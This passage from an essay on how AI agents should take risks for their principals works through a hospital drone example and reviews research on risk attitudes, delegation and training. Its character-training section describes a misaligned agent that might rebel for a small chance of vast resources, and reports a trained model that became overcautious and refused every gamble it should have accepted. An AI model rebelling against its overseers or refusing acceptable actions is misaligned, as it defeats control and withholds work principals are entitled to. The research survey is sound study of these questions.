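Thoma gives several reasons for adopting the users' perspective. It seems unfair to hold users responsible for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of cases. Users are also closer to the harm and have to live with the memory of it. And where people reasonably disagree, a neutral state might let each of them choose a setting. On the other side, the designers are making the large-scale choice, whether or not they acknowledge it. Luck also partly determines which owner's car meets the stumbling pedestrian,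 which is a reason not to put all the blame on that owner.

Even if the designer and user share responsibility, somebody must first decide whether to treat the problem as one flight or a thousand. Thoma notes that the Moral Machine, a website that collected the public's answers to crash dilemmas from 2016 to 2020, simply assumed the perspective of a single car. Its scenarios also left out uncertainty.

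Thoma leaves the choice open and suggests it may depend on the context. A hospital that sends a drone over the ridge every day for three years is in much the same position as the manufacturer. Its own results will average out over many flights, so it has little reason to refuse individual ones. The conflict is sharpest for a clinic that will only ever need one delivery.

### When crashes cluster or fall on different people

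The 3 per cent figure holds only if crashes are independent. Suppose the drones cross the ridge in convoys of 50, and a gust brings down either a whole convoy or none of it. Each drone still has a 2 per cent chance of crashing, and the average total for 1,000 flights is still 5,800. But losing one convoy lowers the total from 10,000 to −500, and the chance of losing at least one of the 20 convoys is about 33 per cent.

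If all 1,000 drones fly in the same gust, the chance of doing worse than the trucks is only 2 per cent, lower than with independent flights. The lower chance is misleading because the total in the bad case is −200,000, whereas independent flights that fall short of the trucks usually do so by a few hundred. The director who squares probabilities again values each flight at 1.7, so having many flights no longer helps.

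Copies of the same product can also fail together because they share a fault, even if they don't fly in the same weather. The new drone that was equally likely to be sound or to crash on 4 per cent of flights also has a 2 per cent risk of crashing on its next flight. If the manufacturer sold 1,000 of these drones, and either all or none had the fault, their total would fall below the trucks' total in nearly half of cases, unless someone noticed the crashes and grounded the rest.

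Independent crashes can still be a problem if they happen to different people. Of the 1,000 hospitals, about 980 end up with 10 and about 20 with −200, so none gets the average of 5.8. They could all get roughly that if each successful hospital paid 4.2 into a fund for the others. A cautious hospital should be glad to join such a fund, but it couldn't compensate a person killed on the ground.

Averages also don't show how risk is distributed among people. A thousand flights over one village and one flight over each of a thousand villages cause the same expected number of crashes, but the people in the single village can object that they bear all the risk. Thoma mentions that expected utility theory, as designers apply it, doesn't account for how risks are distributed before outcomes are known. Thoma sets this problem aside, but a hospital planning flight routes has to deal with it.

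### A proxy or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues consider two models of the relationship between an agent and its user. In the proxy model, the agent represents the user, like a personal assistant who writes letters in someone's name, and copies the user's attitude to risk as closely as possible. In the tool model, the agent is more like a pension fund. Developers fix its attitude to risk, or keep it within limits, and users choose among the products on offer.

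An intermediate design could copy the user's attitude to risk but refuse extreme ones, start from a default and adjust it a little, or be more cautious in medicine than in restaurant bookings. Clatterbuck and colleagues' favourite example of a tool is a menu of investment portfolios. They reproduce figures from the broker Charles Schwab for 1970 to 2014, in which a conservative portfolio returned 8.1 per cent a year with a maximum loss of 14 per cent, and an aggressive one returned 10 per cent with a maximum loss of 44.4 per cent. An investor can compare these without knowing any decision theory, and experts have left portfolios they consider unreasonable off the menu.

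A similar menu for the drone might have three settings:

| Setting | How it values a flight | Highest crash risk it accepts | Choice at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% CVaR | 0.14% | Truck |
| Moderate | Squared probabilities | 1.4% | Truck |
| Neutral | Average | 2.9% | Fly |

Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards the tool model. A fixed product can have a public track record, such as how often a travel assistant's users miss flights, which is harder to establish for an agent tuned to one person. Developers can also choose not to offer reckless settings. The proxy model is better where acting in the user's own way is part of the job, and where exposure to a risk the user dislikes is itself a harm.

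Neither model describes how language models behave by default. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models a series of choices between a guaranteed number of tokens and a gamble with equal chances of a high or low number. Five were more cautious with a human's tokens than with their own. Claude Opus 5, for example, valued a gamble that averaged 10 tokens at 9.1 for itself and at about 8 for a person. The other four, including GPT-5.6, made no meaningful distinction and stayed close to risk-neutral.

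The same models can also become more cautious as the stakes rise. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral about gambles averaging $10 but gave up about 8 per cent of the average to avoid the risk in those averaging $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure rose from 10 to 24 per cent. A hospital that tested such an agent on cheap supplies might find it more cautious with expensive ones. All these gambles had even odds, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would treat a 2 per cent chance of disaster.

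### Taking risks for other people

An agent that chooses for a person can follow that person's attitude to risk, apply a standard attitude whatever the person's own, or use any reasonable attitude, including its designer's. Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) reviews the arguments for each option and finds none conclusive.

The case for following a person's known attitude to risk is strong, but it depends on why people dislike risk. Suppose a financial adviser makes a very risky bet with a cautious client's pension and wins. If the client's caution is only a method of getting money, they have lost nothing. But if they also mind being exposed to the gamble, the adviser has done something bad for them even though they are richer, and the usual reasons for respecting someone's values apply to their attitude to risk too. Those reasons are weaker if caution is only a method, since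 a timid patient might still want a bold surgeon. Even then, respect for autonomy could favour deference, particularly when the agent is making a choice that would normally be the person's own.

Some philosophers would let the decision maker be more cautious than the person they are deciding for. Luc Bovens argues that someone who chooses for others can reasonably refuse to have a disaster happen on their watch. This seems more convincing for a doctor than for a drone, which feels no remorse. It could apply to the drone only through the dispatcher or the manufacturer. People's actual behaviour gives little guidance, since a meta-analysis cited in the review found that what people choose for others has little to do with what they predict the others would choose.

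When the person's attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak recommends using the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In Buchak's example, a carpool driver who discovers that the back seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to have the belts repaired and arrive late. Buchak (2026) connects taking risks for another person with distributing benefits and burdens across people. For instance, a patient's 100 equally likely futures can be pictured as 100 people. Compared with the truck, flying makes 98 of them better off by 6 and two worse off by 204. Anyone who would hesitate to impose that loss on two people to benefit the other 98 has a similar reason to hesitate over the flight.

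Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this default takes account of losses but not of missed opportunities. A client whose adviser is too timid also loses something of value, and assuming that this loss matters less is already risk-averse. The default can also be hard to apply. If a patient will die unless the medicine arrives within an hour, and the truck takes three hours, the truck is the more dangerous choice.

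*Taking Risks on Behalf of Others* (2026), a Princeton thesis about policy on new technologies, argues that a decision maker should always defer to the risk attitudes of the people affected if those attitudes are known. If they are unknown and the choice comes up often, the decision maker should maximise expected utility. If they are unknown and the choice is rare, any reasonable attitude will do when few people are affected, but the decision maker should avoid risk when many are.

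For a drone that flies daily for patients whose attitudes to risk are unknown, the thesis therefore recommends flying, whereas Buchak's default, applied flight by flight, favours the truck. The thesis's recommendation is better if crashes are independent and the losses don't fall on anyone in particular. But a policy used every day can still send all its flights into the same storm, so frequent use alone doesn't justify flying.

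Some principals are reckless. Clatterbuck and colleagues call someone reckless if they know of a risk and don't take adequate precautions, and negligent if they should have known of it and didn't. They argue that developers have a duty of care, so developers should not provide a car that weaves through traffic at 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, even to a driver who likes to drive that way. A limit on the agent's risk-taking is easier to criticize as paternalistic when only the user stands to lose, as when someone wants to put all their savings into lottery tickets.

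Before refusing a risky request, the agent should find out whether it reflects a taste for risk or an unusual need. At a 10 per cent crash risk, an ordinary flight averages −11, so a director who orders it is reckless. If the drone is carrying antivenom and a successful delivery is worth 40, the same flight averages 16, so flying is sensible.

### Where deference runs into trouble

An agent can defer to a principal's attitude to risk only if the principal has one. Clatterbuck and colleagues review evidence that people's choices between lotteries are a poor guide to this attitude. Different tests give different results for how cautious people are, and even for which of two people is more cautious. People also avoid risk more when real money is at stake than they say they would in hypothetical choices. The same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets.

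Broad questions about risk work better. In a German study of about 22,000 people, people's stated willingness to take risks in general predicted their behaviour fairly well. Their attitudes to risk in different areas of life, such as driving, health and money, had correlations of around 0.5, which suggests that willingness to take risks is a real trait but varies a lot from one area to another. The hospital's director could therefore probably pick a sensible row from the menu of settings, but a questionnaire is too imprecise to set a risk limit to two decimal places. The director's attitude to personal investments is also a poor guide to how much risk to accept in medical deliveries.

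Risks to third parties weaken the case for deference much more, because a principal's tolerance covers only the principal's own risks. Suppose 150 of the 200 points lost in a crash fall on residents, and the hospital counts only its own 50. Even a risk-neutral hospital would then fly at crash risks up to 10 per cent instead of 2.9. *Delegation Rights* (2026) is an economic analysis of AI agents that act on users' accounts. It finds more generally that giving users control over their agents does not usually create the right incentive to reduce risks to third parties, unless liability, certification or payments supply what is missing. If the hospital has to pay for the residents' losses, its limit returns to 2.9 per cent.

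The agent can't simply defer to everyone affected either. Suppose each of two clinics would rather have a certain 4 than an even chance of 10 or nothing, and the gamble always gives the 10 to exactly one of them. Deferring to both yields a total of 8, while the gamble yields 10. If the clinics can share the winnings, each gets a certain 5, which both should prefer. If they can't, respecting each clinic's attitude to risk guarantees a lower total. Social choice theorists have proved that such conflicts arise more generally, which is one argument for applying a single attitude to public risks.

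Urgent decisions leave no time to defer. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Its software detected something 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing its classification and did not alert the safety driver until 0.2 seconds before. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that, according to the official investigation, would probably have prevented the crash. The investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

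Clatterbuck and colleagues warn developers against asking for approval at the last second to escape legal liability, because the person then has no chance to endorse the decision. A drone that meets rising wind halfway across the ridge would also be asking too late, so its principal has to decide beforehand how much risk it may take.

### Asking every time or giving a standing instruction

If the agent asks before every flight, the requests for 1,000 flights subtract 1,000 from the total. A single request covering all of them subtracts about 1, whatever the answer. How the agent asks can also change the answer. A director who squares probabilities and gets a separate request each morning will refuse every time, leaving the hospital with 3,000 after 1,000 is subtracted from 4,000 for the requests. Asked once about the whole series, the same director would accept, for an average of about 5,800.

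This gives the agent, or whoever designs its questions, an uncomfortable amount of influence. The honest approach is to present both the single flight, which has a 2 per cent chance of a crash, and the series, which will involve about 20 crashes and has about a 3 per cent chance of doing worse than the truck. The series should count for more if the hospital absorbs the losses, and the single flight should count for more if each loss falls on a different patient.

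People seem to want something between approving an AI's every action and giving it full autonomy. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work scenarios. Their willingness to delegate varied a lot between areas of life, but in written answers they were content for AI to do much of a task as long as a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision. A standing instruction can meet this wish as well as a daily request for approval can, and the record of people who approve request after request suggests that it would often do so better.

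A standing instruction shouldn't cover everything. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that, if an agent's values differ from its principal's, the principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if the difference is tiny. Delegating a known range of decisions is less demanding, because the principal can weigh what the agent is likely to gain and lose within it. For the drone, the instruction might read:

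- Fly if the crash risk is at most 2 per cent, a crash would cost no more than 200, and the route avoids houses.
- Send no more than five drones into the same weather.
- Otherwise send the truck. If the truck would arrive too late, call the duty manager before take-off.
- If conditions change in flight, land at the nearest clear site without asking.
- Stop using this instruction after a year, or as soon as the drone or the route changes.

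The limit of five is there because a limit on each flight does not prevent correlated crashes. The rule for conditions in flight specifies in advance what to do in the urgent case.

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent should also check back after a bad outcome, by telling the user how likely it was and asking whether to keep making such decisions. This is useful, but a single bad outcome can be misread. A hospital that accepts 1,000 flights, each with a 2 per cent chance of a crash, should expect about 20 crashes, so one crash is no evidence that the instruction was wrong. The director may still realise after a crash that losing a drone and its medicine is worse than −200, which would be a good reason to change the instruction.

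## Building the principal's risk attitude into the agent

A standing instruction avoids handovers only if its limits match the risks the principal would accept. The hospital therefore has to find out its director's attitude to risk and convey it to the agent. It can offer the director choices between gambles, study the director's past decisions, or ask for a rule in words or numbers.

### What one choice reveals about α

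Suppose the director judges flights by CVaR at some unknown level α. If the chance of a crash is p, and α is at least p, flying is worth 10 − 210p/α. This equals the truck's 4 when

α = 35p

A director who sends the truck at a crash risk of 2 per cent therefore has an α below 0.7. This bound is loose, but asking the director about other crash risks narrows it.

| Crash risk in the question | Director's choice | Implication |
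|---|---|---|
| 2% | Truck | α below 0.7 |
| 0.5% | Fly | α above 0.175 |
| 1% | Truck | α below 0.35 |

These answers establish what the director would choose at any crash risk below 0.5 per cent or above 1 per cent, so the agent needs to consult the director only about flights in between. The three questions demand as much of the director as three handovers, but the answers apply to every later flight.

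One careless answer can spoil the result. If the director's α is 0.05, the second answer was a mistake, and further questions between 0.5 and 1 per cent will not reveal it. The agent's limit on crash risk would then be at least 0.5 per cent, when the director's is about 0.14 per cent. Repeating some earlier questions in a different order would help to catch such mistakes.

The answers also fit more than one explanation. A risk-neutral director who thinks a crash is as bad as −4,190 makes the same choices as one who uses the 5% CVaR, as long as the crash risk is below 5 per cent. A choice between flights with crash risks of 10 and 20 per cent would distinguish the two directors. The first prefers the safer flight, while the second is indifferent because the 5% CVaR is −200 for both. Few people would be indifferent between those flights, so CVaR is probably only an approximation even for a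 very cautious director.

Similarly, a director who squares probabilities switches to the truck at a crash risk of about 1.4 per cent, as does one with an α of 0.5. But they choose differently between a certain loss of 70 and a flight with a 20 per cent crash risk. The flight is worth about −66 to the director who squares probabilities and −74 to the other, so only the first would fly.

### Inferring the attitude from past decisions

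Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour the rewards that would explain it. A risk-sensitive version also infers the risk attitude. If, according to the log, a dispatcher chose flights at crash risks up to 0.5 per cent and trucks from 1 per cent upwards, the dispatcher's α appears to be between 0.175 and 0.35. This method takes none of the dispatcher's time and uses decisions with real consequences.

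But the inference assumes that the dispatcher knew the odds. A dispatcher who believed every crash risk was twice its true value would have switched at a perceived risk of 1 to 2 per cent, which corresponds to an α between 0.35 and 0.7. The agent would then be too cautious, because it would mistake the dispatcher's false belief for a dislike of risk.

The log may also contain choices that fit no value of α. Even a risk-neutral dispatcher would send the truck at a crash risk of 4 per cent, so a flight at that risk was either a mistake or a response to something the log omits, such as an urgent patient. The learner has to allow for some mistakes, and the number it allows affects the α it finds. If the dispatcher changed behaviour partway through, for example by refusing all flights for a month after a crash, a learner that pools the whole log will average two attitudes. The α learned from the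 log also reflects the dispatcher's attitude to risk, which may differ from the director's.

### Telling the agent directly

Direct instruction avoids this guesswork, but the director has to turn a feeling into a rule. Telling the agent to "be careful" lets it decide how careful to be. Telling it to "use the 5% CVaR" is precise, but few directors would know that this forbids any flight with more than a 1 in 700 chance of a crash. The hospital should therefore show the director what a setting would do on ordinary days before adopting it, and specify whether it applies to one flight or to a year's total.

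OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, use instructions of this kind. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users give the agents goals, define what the agents may do on their own, and can set custom rules. A separate check takes place before a dot acts. The rules can state the user's limits, but the user still has to choose those limits well.

### When some of the feedback is false

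Many systems learn what people value by asking a person to pick the better of two completed runs. Ni and Lai study how false answers affect an agent that learns this way and maximises CVaR. After each run, a person compares it with a fixed reference run. An adversary who has seen the honest answer may reverse it, up to C times in K runs. The learner receives the resulting answers, d features describing each run, the limit C and the risk level α.

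The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. It keeps a set of weights that are plausible given the answers to its comparisons, and plans using the most favourable ones. A false answer does the most damage where few other answers concern the same features, so the method gives such comparisons less influence. It sets each comparison's influence before the answer arrives.

Regret here is the total amount by which the agent's CVaR falls short of the best policy's over K runs. If the agent knows the odds, its regret grows no faster than

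(d/κ) · √(K/α) + (d/κ) · C/α

ignoring constants, logarithms and smaller terms. κ is the lowest rate at which the person's answers respond to a difference in reward. The first term comes from ordinary noise and the second from the false answers. Moving from the worst 5 per cent to the worst 1 per cent multiplies the first by about 2.2 and the second by 5. Over 10,000 runs, about 22 false answers are enough for the second term to match the first at the 5% level, compared with 100 for an agent that maximises the average.

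CVaR is more vulnerable because it can give a bad run up to 1/α times its ordinary weight. Suppose false answers cause the drone to score a crash at −100 instead of −200. The average value of flying rises by 2 points, from 5.8 to 7.8, but the 5% CVaR rises by 40, from −74 to −34. An adversary may not need many false answers, since only about 20 of every 1,000 flights end in a crash.

In experiments with four kinds of attack, the method had lower regret than a version that gave all comparisons equal influence. The guarantee is weakest for catastrophes that everyone recognises. Nearly everyone prefers a truck delivery over a crash, whether the crash scores −200 or −2,000, so their answers barely distinguish the two scores. This makes κ close to zero and the bound very large.

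The method also doesn't learn α, which someone has to supply. Comparing a successful flight with a crash shows which outcome the person prefers, but not how large a chance of a crash they would accept. To learn that, the method would need the person to compare gambles before knowing how they turned out.

### Training caution into a model's character

With a language model, designers can describe the risk attitude in words and train the model to behave accordingly. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this as a safeguard against misaligned agents, whose goals conflict with what people want. A risk-neutral misaligned agent might rebel for a small chance of enormous resources, and people could not afford to pay it enough to cooperate. A sufficiently risk-averse one might accept a modest but reliable payment instead.

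Their target is the entropic measure with β = 0.01 per dollar. An agent with this attitude values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. This measure depends on the units of reward, so the agent would send the truck if a point on the drone's scale were worth a dollar, but fly the drone if it were worth ten cents.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote twelve "constitutions", lists of 8 to 13 first-person statements about the agent's character. The constitutions differed in three ways:

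- they included no, two or four worked examples of gambles;
- they described what the agent is like ("I am risk-averse") or what it does in certain situations;
- they either listed sample values of the utility function or did not.

Three control constitutions described a risk-neutral agent, a risk-seeking agent and the keeper of a small-town mineral collection, who had no stated views on risk.

One copy of the model had the constitution in its prompt, and a second copy was trained to give similar responses without it. The 960 training situations posed open-ended questions, such as whether to take a better-paid but less secure job. None offered a menu of gambles with numerical odds, as the main test did. The table shows how often each model chose the option that best fitted the target attitude, averaged over medium, high and astronomical stakes. The last two columns show how often it preferred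 immediate reward in a separate test, and the figure after training is averaged over all twelve constitutions.

| Model | Fits target: untrained | Fits target: best trained version | Fits target: same constitution in prompt | Prefers immediate reward: untrained | Prefers immediate reward: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 53.7% | 84.6% | 55.4% | 68.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 85.6% | 87.3% | 24.6% | 43.3% |
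| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 39.3% | 85.8% | 32.9% | 71.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 90.5% | 87.8% | 7.1% | 25.6% |

The aversion carried over well to new stakes in the two Gemma models, but much less in the two Qwen models. Putting the constitution in the prompt worked on all four, but the protection disappears if someone removes the prompt. The controls suggest that the constitution's content mattered. Training the largest Gemma model on the risk-seeking constitution lowered its score to 3 per cent, and the mineral collector's constitution left it at 19 per cent.

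The results were different when Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for example by describing the odds in words or hiding the decision inside a longer piece of work. The best trained Qwen models chose the target option in 90 and 95 per cent of cases on average, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on worked gambles. But for the Gemma models, training on worked gambles did as well or better.

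The largest Gemma model also became too cautious. It refused all 64 gambles in a test where the target attitude favours accepting, though it had accepted them all before training. When dividing a budget between a safe option and a gamble, it typically put nothing into the gamble, while the right share was typically 13 per cent. A drone with this fault might never fly, however small the crash risk. A test that offered only bad gambles would not reveal the fault.

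The stronger preference for immediate reward is the most consistent side effect. It could undermine caution, because an agent that discounts the future more heavily gives less weight to a crash many steps away. Some of the increase may come from character training in general, since the mineral collector's constitution raised the preference from 33 to 53 per cent in the larger Qwen model, though not in the larger Gemma model. Dhoot and colleagues warn against using risk-aversion training as a safety layer before people understand such side effects.

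This training also targets the agent's attitude to risking its own resources, but the drone needs to follow the hospital's attitude to risking the hospital's resources. Every risk-averse constitution includes a statement that the agent should follow a user's risk preferences when the user's resources are at stake. In tests with a user's money, the best trained version of the larger Gemma model chose the cautious target option 26 per cent of the time, up from 21 per cent before training. For the smaller model, the figure rose from 23 to 57 per cent. A hospital would have to test separately whether an agent follows the director's attitude or applies its own.

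### Drift when resources run low

An agent with the right risk attitude can still take the wrong risks if it bears only part of a loss. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) studies agents whose budget grows with rewards and shrinks with losses. When the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop. It cannot lose more than its budget, but its principal may have to bear the rest of a larger loss.

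In their example, an AI assistant can give a moderate or a very detailed answer. The moderate answer scores 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, an average of 7. The detailed answer scores 10 with probability 0.95 and −100 with probability 0.05, an average of 4.5. An assistant with a budget of 10 and one answer left can lose only 10 either way, so the average becomes 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the detailed one. It therefore gives the detailed answer, even though nobody told it to seek risk.

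The drone would behave similarly if it had an account of 50 and one delivery left. A crash would count as −50, so flying would be worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 8.8. The drone would fly at any crash risk up to 10 per cent, while even a risk-neutral hospital would stop at 2.9 per cent.

With many deliveries left, the drone can become too cautious instead, because a crash would also end its chance of later rewards. If those rewards are worth more than 240, a 2 per cent chance of losing them makes flying worth less than the truck's 4. A risk-neutral hospital that could replace the drone would still want it to fly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that low budgets encourage risk-seeking near the end of a task and caution when much of it remains. With a large enough budget, the agent goes back to maximising the average reward.

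A larger crash penalty does not help when the account is low, because the drone can lose only 50 whether the official penalty is 200 or 2,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the principal can instead reward the outcomes of an alternative that never leads to the bad one. In the last-delivery case, raising the truck's reward above 8.8 would be enough. This remedy might not work if every available action could end in a crash, as with the ridge and the valley. A simpler solution for the hospital is to deduct the full loss from the agent's score even when the account is empty.

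Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried a small game on five language models. Each model started with $1 and could take a certain $1 per round or bet on a coin flip that won or lost $10, and the game ended if the money ran out. With three rounds to play, the three reasoning models bet on the coin when told to think as long as they needed, but took the certain dollar when told to answer quickly. The two models without reasoning also took the dollar. With ten rounds, all five took it. These results match the theory, but the researchers present them as a qualitative illustration, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

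### What developers write down

AI developers also publish general rules for how their models should handle consequences and uncertainty. OpenAI's main document is the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement of the October 2026 version, says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

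Harm minimisation is one of the five values in OpenAI's Model Spec. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of actions. A risk-neutral agent and a very cautious one can both account for a foreseeable 2 per cent chance of a crash and still choose differently. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a new section on oversight calls for the model to make errors and risks visible and not to evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. An agent can meet these requirements and still fly without asking, as long as it reports the risk and accepts an order to stop.

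In an older version, OpenAI (2025) gives more detail about when to ask, telling the model to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. For mistakes in carrying out a task, it recommends measures that include limiting side effects and expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly calls for agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

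These rules give the drone a reason to ask about the director's tolerance, but not about the gust. Limiting side effects favours the truck, but does not determine how much expected value the drone should give up for it. Anthropic's default rules for screening Claude Code's actions are more specific about irreversible harm, since they cover mass deletion, but they also do not determine how to handle a small known chance of an accident.

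Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases. The drone example is one of these hard cases.

Evidence that models follow these documents is limited. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and KIberblick adds that only use can show how well they follow it. Mikaelson and colleagues also found that a model's caution can change with the stakes. Before relying on such an agent, the hospital should test it on choices with known odds at the stakes it will face, including some gambles it should accept.
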